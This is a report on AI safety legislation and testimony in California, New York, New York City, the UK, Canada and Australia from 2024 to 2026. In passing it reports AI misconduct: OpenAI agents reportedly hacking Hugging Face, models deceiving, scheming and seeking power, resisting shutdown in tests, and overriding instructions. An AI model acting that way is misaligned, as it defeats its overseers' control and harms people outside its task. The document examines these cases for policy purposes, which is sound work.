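The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as attacks that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

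Google, Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several business associations opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it.

Anthropic at first neither supported nor opposed the bill. In July 2024, it sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a "support if amended" letter listing the changes it wanted. The committee amended the bill in August, and Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals.

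| Request | Who made it | Result in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the proposed state agency for frontier models | Anthropic | Dropped, though a new board kept some of its work |
| Limit penalties before a model has caused harm | Anthropic | Largely adopted |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Anthropic | Refused |
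| Spare people who adapt open models cheaply | Open-source developers | Adopted for anyone who spent less than $10 million on the adaptation |

Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not fully endorse it. The bill passed both houses. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He reasoned that the bill could miss a small model that made decisions about patients or borrowers but would cover a large one doing routine work.

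After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, along those lines. Encode and Economic Security California Action again sponsored the bill, joined by the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Business associations still opposed it, but Anthropic endorsed it in early September and Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

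SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They don't have to hire outside auditors or build a shutdown mechanism into their models.

The governor's own advisers had recommended most of the contents of SB 53, and that may have been enough for it to succeed, even without Anthropic's support or the sponsors' better judgment about what to ask for. Neither bill's outcome seems to have depended on hearing testimony. The sponsors did their most important work in drafting the bills, and opponents won their concessions through letters and meetings.

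The law leaves some decisions to officials. For instance, the Office of Emergency Services may write regulations that let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of to the state. OpenAI had asked Newsom to go further and treat companies that follow federal or European safety agreements as complying with state law. If the office proposes a reporting regulation, AI risk groups should be able to argue over what counts as equivalent, a question narrow enough to suit a written comment.

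### The RAISE Act and SB 315

New York's RAISE Act started out stronger than SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it in June 2025.

In New York, unlike in California, the governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power in December 2025 to replace much of the RAISE Act with language modeled on California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California normally requires. An office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can write rules. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

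A group that had testified for the original bill would have had no hearing at which to defend it against these changes, and would have needed a contact in the governor's office or an ally among the legislators negotiating them. Technology companies had also lobbied Hochul for changes. She may have given them what they wanted, or she may have cared more about matching California's rules.

Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Encode had pushed for outside audits there after failing to win them in California. Working in several states helps a national group because a defeat in one legislature delays its campaign by a year rather than ending it.

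### Who got a seat in January 2026

A month after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Senator Kristen Gonzalez held her hearing on the New York AI Act, which concerns AI used in high-risk decisions, such as who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. The bill would require outside audits and notice to people before an AI system helps decide their case. It would also let them appeal to a human and sue.

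The New York State Senate's report lists nine witnesses on the first three panels. Two represented unions with a combined 295,000 workers, and four spoke for industry associations. The other three came from Zillow (a property website), the Partnership for New York City (a business group) and the Greater New York Hospital Association. None came from an AI risk group, which is unsurprising because the bill contains little about models escaping human control.

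Union representatives described problems that had already occurred. Odetty Tineo of DC 37, which represents city workers, cited an audit of a tool that helps child welfare officials decide which families to investigate. The tool used data more than a decade old and relied on factors that stood in for race and income. Caseworkers had no formal way to resolve disagreements with it. Mia McDonald of the Communications Workers of America described broadband technicians whose employers tracked them by GPS and might discipline them for stopping to use a bathroom.

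Legislators can check claims like these by asking for the audit or calling a caseworker, but they can't check predictions of a catastrophe that way.

Industry witnesses objected more to the proposed methods than to the goal. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, which represents 550 companies, said there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed auditing standard, so companies would hire whoever gave them a good result. He wanted the attorney general to test AI systems secretly, much as housing groups send fake applicants to catch landlords who discriminate. Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management had helped write the rules for an earlier New York City law on hiring software. He said the law's vague definitions led some employers to do more than it required and others to delay using the software.

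Senator Michelle Hinchey thought the panel had contradicted itself by saying that existing law was good enough but also that state rules could not work and AI needed a national standard. The two positions can be consistent, since a company can believe that ordinary discrimination law covers AI and still worry about having to comply with 50 different AI statutes. Senator Gustavo Rivera asked whether companies had argued in court that discrimination law did not apply to their AI tools, and Spyropoulos could not say.

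Under questioning, Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance conceded that companies using AI for high-risk decisions should have to assess its effects and manage the risks. She opposed outside audits and private lawsuits, but Gonzalez can now quote a software trade group in favor of part of her bill.

Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City asked for more discussion before any regulation. Gonzalez replied that her committee had been holding discussions for years, and asked when regulation would become appropriate. Peña did not give a time and had no narrower version of the bill to offer, although he named private lawsuits as his members' main concern. This account comes from the office of the senator who sponsored the bill, so it may be a little harsh on her opponents' answers.

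### Present harms and catastrophe

Gonzalez had opened the hearing with examples of harms already on record, including a lawsuit over discrimination by résumé-screening software and reports of chatbots driving vulnerable people toward self-harm. Advocates who work on such problems often object to laws like SB 53 because they would not address these harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The child welfare tool could treat thousands of families unfairly without coming close to meeting that definition.

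Conversely, the New York AI Act would probably not apply if a model copied itself out of a company's computers during training. The act applies when an AI system helps make an important decision about somebody, and no landlord or employer would have used the model to decide anything.

The two camps' bills mostly cover different dangers, so a legislature could pass both. But the camps compete for attention, because a committee has limited time and a governor who has just signed one AI law may feel that she has dealt with the subject. Advocates focused on present harms also worry that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. AI risk groups could answer that the danger is the same whether or not talking about it helps the companies' reputations, and that a law passed only after a documented case would come too late to prevent extinction.

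Legislators do not always split into the same camps as advocates. Gounardes, who had just led the RAISE Act through the Senate, spent his time in January on workplace surveillance and Amazon's reported plan to replace more than half a million workers with robots. He asked the industry panelists whether any of them would support a tax on automation, and none committed to doing so.

### Ten bills in New York City

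By the fall of 2026 catastrophe had become the more prominent subject. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, proposed ten AI bills in September. She told *Fortune* that the Council was not trying to stifle innovation, according to Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, and Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describe the main proposals:

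- Under the lead bill, a business could not sell or deploy an AI system in the city until a third party had validated it, and the system would need a "kill switch" that a human could operate. Each violation could cost up to $25,000.
- Employees and some contractors who report AI dangers would get legal protection.
- A person whose complaint led to a penalty could receive 25 percent of the money.
- People could sue a company if its weak safeguards allowed foreseeable misuse of its AI.
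- City contractors would have to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.

The lead bill tries to satisfy both camps by having validators look at privacy and unequal effects on different groups as well as safety. The drawback is that it could reach far more companies than SB 53, which concentrates on a handful of large developers. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion article in a startup publication, argues that a city-run permit system for every AI tool would hurt startups most. This somewhat overstates the proposal, since outside validators would do the reviewing, and other accounts suggest that only some systems would need it. But a startup would still have to pay for validation, which a large company could afford more easily.

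The bill would also do little about the danger that most worries AI risk groups, which is losing control of a model. The city can restrict what businesses sell or use within its borders, but companies could still train models elsewhere, and a model could become uncontrollable before its developer released it.

### The hearing of October 5

Menin called a hearing of the Committee of the Whole, which includes all 51 council members and rarely meets. The hearing lasted almost ten hours, and 106 people spoke.

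Menin had wanted the heads of the AI companies to testify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta also sent a representative. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, did not agree, and the Council subpoenaed it, but it still did not appear on October 5. Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*, notes that Menin had never used her subpoena power before.

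Former employees spoke first. Menin had invited Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September with a series of posts about the danger of AI. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he told the Council. He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, joined by video. Turner said the companies were building "our own adversary here at home."

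Coxon had seen how Anthropic worked, so he was speaking partly as an eyewitness when he said that AI companies move fast and fix problems later. His estimate of the chance of losing control was a judgment about the future. It was better informed than most people's because of his job, but many researchers with similar experience would give a much lower number. A council member could easily treat both statements as inside information.

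Coxon's testimony supported the reason for the bills more than the bills themselves. He said kill switches might help in the short term but would probably not keep people safe in the long run, and that the world needed to slow the development of frontier models. The Council has no power to order such a slowdown.

Menin asked each of the companies' witnesses to put a number on the risk of catastrophe. According to KSAT, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said she did not know whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent and did not think it mattered, because none of those was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best."

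Menin gave Dwyer's answer too little credit. Dwyer went on to say that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. If Coxon is right that nobody knows how to control any AI system, OpenAI could not meet that standard and should stop training. Companies have seldom given AI risk groups such a useful statement, and their witnesses were speaking under oath. A percentage would probably have given the Council little beyond a headline, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate one.

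Menin learned more by asking about insurance. The privacy organization EPIC (2026) says that none of the four representatives could confirm that their company had insurance against catastrophic harm. This matters for the bill that would let people sue, because a victim gains little from winning a case against a company that can't pay.

The companies' representatives could not fully answer some other questions. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that a member asked about researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue AI agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

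Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would fight hardest. The question was clever because an honest answer would have shown the Council which rule the companies expected to burden them most.

### Where present harms came in

In the New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026), Williams also criticized two camps in discussions of AI, "doomerism" and "denialism." He defined the first as the idea that AI has already won and will take over the world. The harms he listed included suicides, fake sexual images, scams, and violence that people had planned with chatbots.

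Coxon does not fit that definition of a doomer, because he asked for a slowdown, which would be pointless if AI had already won. Williams was also closer to the AI risk groups than his wording suggests. He wanted to limit people's exposure to AI until companies had shown it was safe, and he brought up a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to preserve itself. The theory is one of the main arguments for thinking that advanced AI could escape control.

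EPIC took a similar middle position. In the title of its account of the hearing, it called for addressing harms "already affecting New Yorkers," but it also took the former employees' warnings seriously. Its complaint was about priorities, and it did not tell the Council that catastrophe was impossible.

EPIC's counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, testified almost nine hours into the official video of the hearing. The former employees had spoken that morning, when the room was full and reporters still had time to write. The Associated Press, Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal* all quoted Coxon in their news reports, and none mentioned EPIC.

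None of the three mentions a PauseAI member or any other ordinary resident by name. A PauseAI member who wanted to speak would probably have waited at least as long as EPIC did. She might have had a better chance of reaching her own council member with a short letter before the hearing than with testimony.

### SpaceXAI's turn

The Council was preparing to ask a judge to enforce its subpoena when SpaceXAI gave in. On October 16 Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceX's director of global government affairs, testified by video to the Council's technology committee in a session that had little to do with extinction. EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that a former employee, Devin Kim, told members the company had regarded "tasteful nudes" as acceptable. Menin said Grok, the company's AI model, had taken seconds to produce sexualized pictures of her face.

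She called the company's testimony unacceptable and not credible. She could demonstrate this harm herself, and she had a witness who had seen the policy from the inside. No witness on October 5 had been able to show members a loss of control in the same way. AI risk groups might therefore show legislators safety tests in which a model deceived its operators or tried to avoid shutdown. Members could watch a test and ask how it worked, though such tests don't prove that a catastrophe is coming.

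### What the Council has passed

The ten bills were still under consideration on October 16, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the technology committee, promised the Council would keep working on legislation. As of early December, the Council appears not to have voted on any of the bills.

The council did pass a different measure on algorithms, voting on November 12 (Berg, 2026, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*) to stop businesses from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. Menin had sponsored that bill too, and it passed by 44 votes to 5 (Common Dreams, *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). It appears to have been separate from the ten.

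The pricing ban was easier to vote for. Every shopper can understand it, the city's consumer agency already handles similar complaints, and it does not require a new profession of AI validators. Ten hours of alarming testimony did not quickly turn the catastrophe bills into law, but those bills were only a couple of months old, and one comparison can't show that bills about present harms generally do better.

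### Other pressures on lawmakers

Menin announced the Council's bills before anyone testified in October, so the witnesses could not have inspired them. Coxon may have had some effect earlier through his resignation, which attracted worldwide attention. Within days, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed that AI development should slow down. Coxon did all that on social media, and most Council members had presumably heard his argument before he testified. His appearance mainly let them question him about it.

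The pressure began even earlier, with the summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without its knowledge, and more disclosures followed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several bills in Congress from those weeks. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, well before Coxon resigned. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, cited the Hugging Face hack. The Council's kill switch looks more like a response to those events, or a copy of the federal idea, than a witness's proposal.

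Inaction in Washington was another reason for the city to act. President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax," and the House had only one week in September to act before its election break. Menin said she hoped a city law would spur the federal government. She also had an obvious political reason to hold the hearing, since few city officials get to question the world's largest AI companies on a subject that voters are suddenly worried about.

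Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the Council that they supported various guardrails, including third-party evaluators. Their support makes it easier for a cautious member to vote yes. It also gives the companies a way to influence the details, as Anthropic's support did in Sacramento, and it may not extend to a particular city's validators or to fines of $25,000. In January, trade associations had told the state Senate that outside audits could not work yet. The two positions are compatible, because testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities differs from auditing hiring software for bias, but the Council's lead bill would require validators to do some of both.

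California legislators also questioned AI executives and experts in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Two legislatures on opposite coasts took up the same subject within a month, which suggests they were reacting to the same events and would probably have held hearings of some kind even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

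The former employees could still affect the details. Coxon told the Council that a kill switch would not be enough, and a member who took him seriously might also ask for, say, a duty to tell the city when a model has resisted shutdown in tests. Such a change in the next version of the lead bill would be fairly good evidence that the testimony had influenced it.

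## Evidence to parliamentary inquiries and consultations in the UK, Canada and Australia

A British select committee investigates a subject, questions witnesses and publishes a report with recommendations, and the government decides whether to act on them. The committee cannot rewrite a bill after hearing a witness, as members of the New York City Council can.

In July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each house of Parliament, opened an inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI. Its September 2026 report recommended, among many other things, a ban on developing AI that might escape human control. This is close to what ControlAI campaigns for, so the inquiry is a good test of what submitting evidence can achieve.

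### How a select committee inquiry works

A committee starts by publishing its questions and inviting written evidence from anyone. According to ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a submission from a European civil society organization, this call ran from July 25 to September 5, 2025, which gave small groups six weeks in summer to respond.

The committee decides which submissions to publish and can take a long time to publish them. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, which asked for mandatory bias checks on high-risk systems, came out on April 28, 2026, two months after the last hearing, though members could have read it much earlier. The committee probably received at least 87 submissions, since this one is numbered RAI0087.

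The Joint Committee on Human Rights invites its witnesses, so people can't simply turn up and speak, as a volunteer can in Sacramento. A written submission can lead to an invitation, as Privacy International reports of its own in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, gave oral evidence based on a submission she had written with seven colleagues (Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, *RAi UK Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*, 2025). Witnesses can also add to their evidence afterwards. At the first hearing, the chair invited the panel to write in with further points for the final report (transcript in Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

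The Joint Committee on Human Rights considers all requests but doesn't respond directly to everyone, according to a notice on the web page for its inquiry *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*.

The UK government normally replies to a committee's report within about two months, and it can reject every recommendation. In *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee welcomed the government's confirmation that it no longer favored a broad copyright exception for AI training, a change ministers had already announced in March. She wanted legal requirements on transparency, but ministers offered to develop "best practice".

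### What the witnesses told the committee

Lord Alton, then chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, was thinking about extinction from AI before any AI risk researcher testified. In a post from the week of the first hearing, reproduced in *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Alton, 2025), he said he had quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threats.

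The first witnesses had other concerns. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that very few British rules applied to developing, adapting or selling AI. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, thought artificial general intelligence was distracting people and said it was "not the issue here". He was more worried that AI could pass for a human and persuade people of things that could hurt them.

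Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, testified by invitation to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on December 17, 2025, alongside Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI at work. Baroness Lawrence asked whether large technology companies could be trusted to regulate themselves. Both said no. Yampolskiy added that trust made little difference, because the companies didn't know how to control the systems they were trying to build. According to the transcript, he said that none of them had published even "a rigorous blog post" explaining how to control superintelligence at any level of capability.

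That claim is sweeping, since AI companies have published a lot of research on supervising models more capable than today's, some of it rigorous. But they haven't shown that any method would work on a superintelligence, so his broader point still holds.

Lord Murray asked how a government could stop anyone from building one. Yampolskiy suggested treating the technology as a national and international security problem and banning its development wherever a government has control. He cited the regulation of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a precedent. He said companies could still make a lot of money from narrow tools, such as systems that predict protein shapes.

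He also proposed that inspectors tell the two apart by how varied their training data was. A general superintelligence would need data of nearly every kind, while a biological tool might need only DNA sequences. He conceded that this would at best delay the problem. He didn't discuss ordinary chatbots, which already learn from extremely varied data. To avoid banning them as well, a regulator would need some further test, perhaps a limit on computing power.

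Sir Desmond Swayne brought up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he had received as unsolicited mail. He had never heard of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote it and co-founded MIRI. He asked the witnesses how worried they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten.

"Eleven," Yampolskiy said. Swayne asked whether he should build a bunker, and Yampolskiy told him that bunkers wouldn't help.

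Mollick put himself at four or five, but told members not to let his rating discourage them from listening to "the 11s". He had good reason to be modest about forecasts. In 2022, he said, some of the world's best forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8 percent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in 2025.

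The two professors disagreed more about method than the numbers suggest. Mollick wanted officials to watch for harms and respond quickly, because nobody can predict all the effects of such a widely used technology. This makes sense for chatbots that damage people's mental health, but it would be useless against a disaster that left nobody to respond, which is why Yampolskiy wanted to prohibit the technology in advance. Mollick himself said that existential risk and present harms were different conversations.

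Iulian Serban of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, testified to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on January 14. In the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), he called current language models "brittle black boxes" whose behavior their makers can't predict. He said researchers had seen them deceive, scheme and seek power, and that the consequences could be catastrophic if nobody acted.

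Serban divided the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior such as lying, leaks of private data, and harm that builds up over months, as when a teenager becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. At least the last two could be considered human rights issues, which were the committee's subject. Yampolskiy had asked for a ban, but Serban mostly described an engineering solution. LawZero was designing an AI with no goals beyond its instructions, and its first product would be a guardrail that other companies could add to their models. Rules requiring such guardrails would presumably help LawZero find users, though it doesn't seek a profit.

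### From the evidence to the recommendations

The committee wants an AI bill that puts heavier duties on riskier systems. *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, lists its main recommendations. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before release. A new independent regulator could test AI systems, stop companies from launching them and order unsafe ones off the market. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, which currently relies on their cooperation.

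The recommendation to give developers duties is the easiest to trace. In October, Birtwistle told the committee that almost no rules covered the development of AI. In January, Baroness Kennedy asked Serban and two other witnesses whether developers of foundation models, the large models that companies build other products on, should have specific obligations to avoid risks to human rights. One answered "Definitely," and the chair noted that they seemed unanimous. The committee then concluded that existing law leaves too much responsibility with the businesses that use AI, and recommended duties at every stage from design onward. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* credits witnesses with the complaint about missing duties.

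The hearings may have mostly confirmed an opinion Kennedy already held. At the first hearing, she said experts had told her in earlier informal discussions that AI passed through too many hands for anyone to assign responsibility. She had disagreed and compared AI companies to Ford, saying its owners are responsible for its cars whether or not they understand engines.

Serban's testimony also seems to have influenced the report. According to the same Mondaq summary, the report includes witnesses' warnings about language models that nobody can fully understand or predict, and about behavior out of line with human values. These warnings are very close to what Serban said, though the summary names no witness. On loss of control, the committee also cited OpenAI's security incident of July 2026, five months after the last hearing, as proof that AI systems can ignore or override instructions.

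The source of the proposed ban on superintelligence is harder to trace. The committee listed superintelligence among the practices to prohibit, along with subliminal techniques and misuse of biometric data, and left the details to a public consultation. The ban resembles Yampolskiy's advice, but Alex Sobel, who had replaced Alton as chair by the time the report came out, is not listed among the members present when Yampolskiy testified.

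Sobel had another source for the idea. On September 7, a week before the report, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that he was about to propose a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and that ControlAI had drafted it. The group may have persuaded him, or it may have chosen him because he already agreed. The committee's report also needed other members' support. Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI UK appears to have publicized written evidence to the inquiry, though ControlAI had less need to submit any because it was drafting the chair's bill.

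The Joint Committee on Human Rights didn't emphasize the ban either. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, listed several uses of AI that a law might prohibit but didn't mention superintelligence. Anyone who read only the release would have thought the report was mainly about discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge automated decisions.

The committee also went against some of the evidence it received when its final report recommended a dedicated AI regulator, which some members had already favored. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". At least 13 British regulators deal with AI in some way. At a hearing in February, regulators preferred better coordination among themselves to a single AI regulator, according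 to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

### The government's response

A government spokesperson's first reaction was noncommittal. According to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*, the spokesperson said that AI brought both opportunities and risks, and that Britain had the best-resourced AI security institute in the world. The committee had not praised the institute's voluntary arrangements or its lack of legal powers, and the spokesperson did not offer to change either.

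The full reply was due by November 14, 2026, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. Privacy International says the deadline passed "with no commitments", which could mean that no reply came or that the reply promised nothing. Privacy International and other organizations have since written to the prime minister to complain.

Sobel's own bill is also unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, which the government doesn't back, and such bills seldom become law, though they give a member a chance to make the case in Parliament. A speech supporting the bill, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

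### Canadian committees

ControlAI was more directly involved in Canada, where people connected with the group testified. The ethics committee of the House of Commons began studying the challenges of AI and its regulation under a motion of September 2025. One witness, Connor Leahy, asked the government to publicly recognize superintelligence as an extinction risk, start negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from developing it in Canada, according to the House of Commons of Canada transcript.

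The House of Commons of Canada record of the same meeting shows that Gabriel Alfour, who helped found ControlAI, spoke next and had up to five minutes. That is more time than speakers get at the public microphone in California, and members could then ask questions.

Leahy's requests suited a committee that had no bill to consider. The government could carry out the first in a single statement, at almost no cost. Canada could act on the third alone, but doing so would have little effect on the companies most likely to build superintelligence, which are in other countries. Only the second request addresses those companies, and it depends on foreign governments.

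Outside committee hearings, some Canadian politicians have endorsed a ban. In its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI asks Canada to negotiate a verifiable international ban. The statement's supporters include two senators, several MPs and the Bloc Québécois, whose MPs signed as a group. The list is better evidence of support than an invitation to testify, because a committee can invite witnesses whose views its members reject. However, the list doesn't show whether the hearings persuaded anyone.

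A Senate committee heard a similar request in April 2026. The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) describes a witness who wanted a ban on superintelligence to protect democracy as well as human life. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology is also studying AI, including its safety, and its order of reference requires a final report by December 31, 2026.

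### Government consultations in Australia and Canada

In September 2024, Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It suggested applying them to general-purpose models too, and gave the public about a month to comment. The proposal gave AI risk groups specific text to respond to, unlike the White House's request for ideas the following year.

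The Australian government didn't turn the guardrails into law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, urged it to pause work on them. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws, alongside a new AI Safety Institute, which PauseAI Australia counts as one of its achieved goals. The volunteers' consultation response of September 2025 came almost a year too late for the guardrails consultation. Even careful amendments sent in 2024 would have applied to rules that were never enacted, as happened with comments on the US Commerce Department's reporting rule.

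Canada's consultation on its next AI strategy was much broader. It ran for 30 days in October 2025 and drew more than 11,000 responses, slightly more than the White House received, although the US has about eight times as many people. The industry department used language models from several companies to help sort the answers, including models from Cohere, a Canadian developer with a stake in the strategy.

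There is no sign that this biased the results, and officials could hardly have read so many answers closely in a few weeks. A more likely problem, as with the AI-labeled responses to the White House, is that a request for a treaty against superintelligence and a complaint about an unreliable chatbot might both be categorized as "safety".
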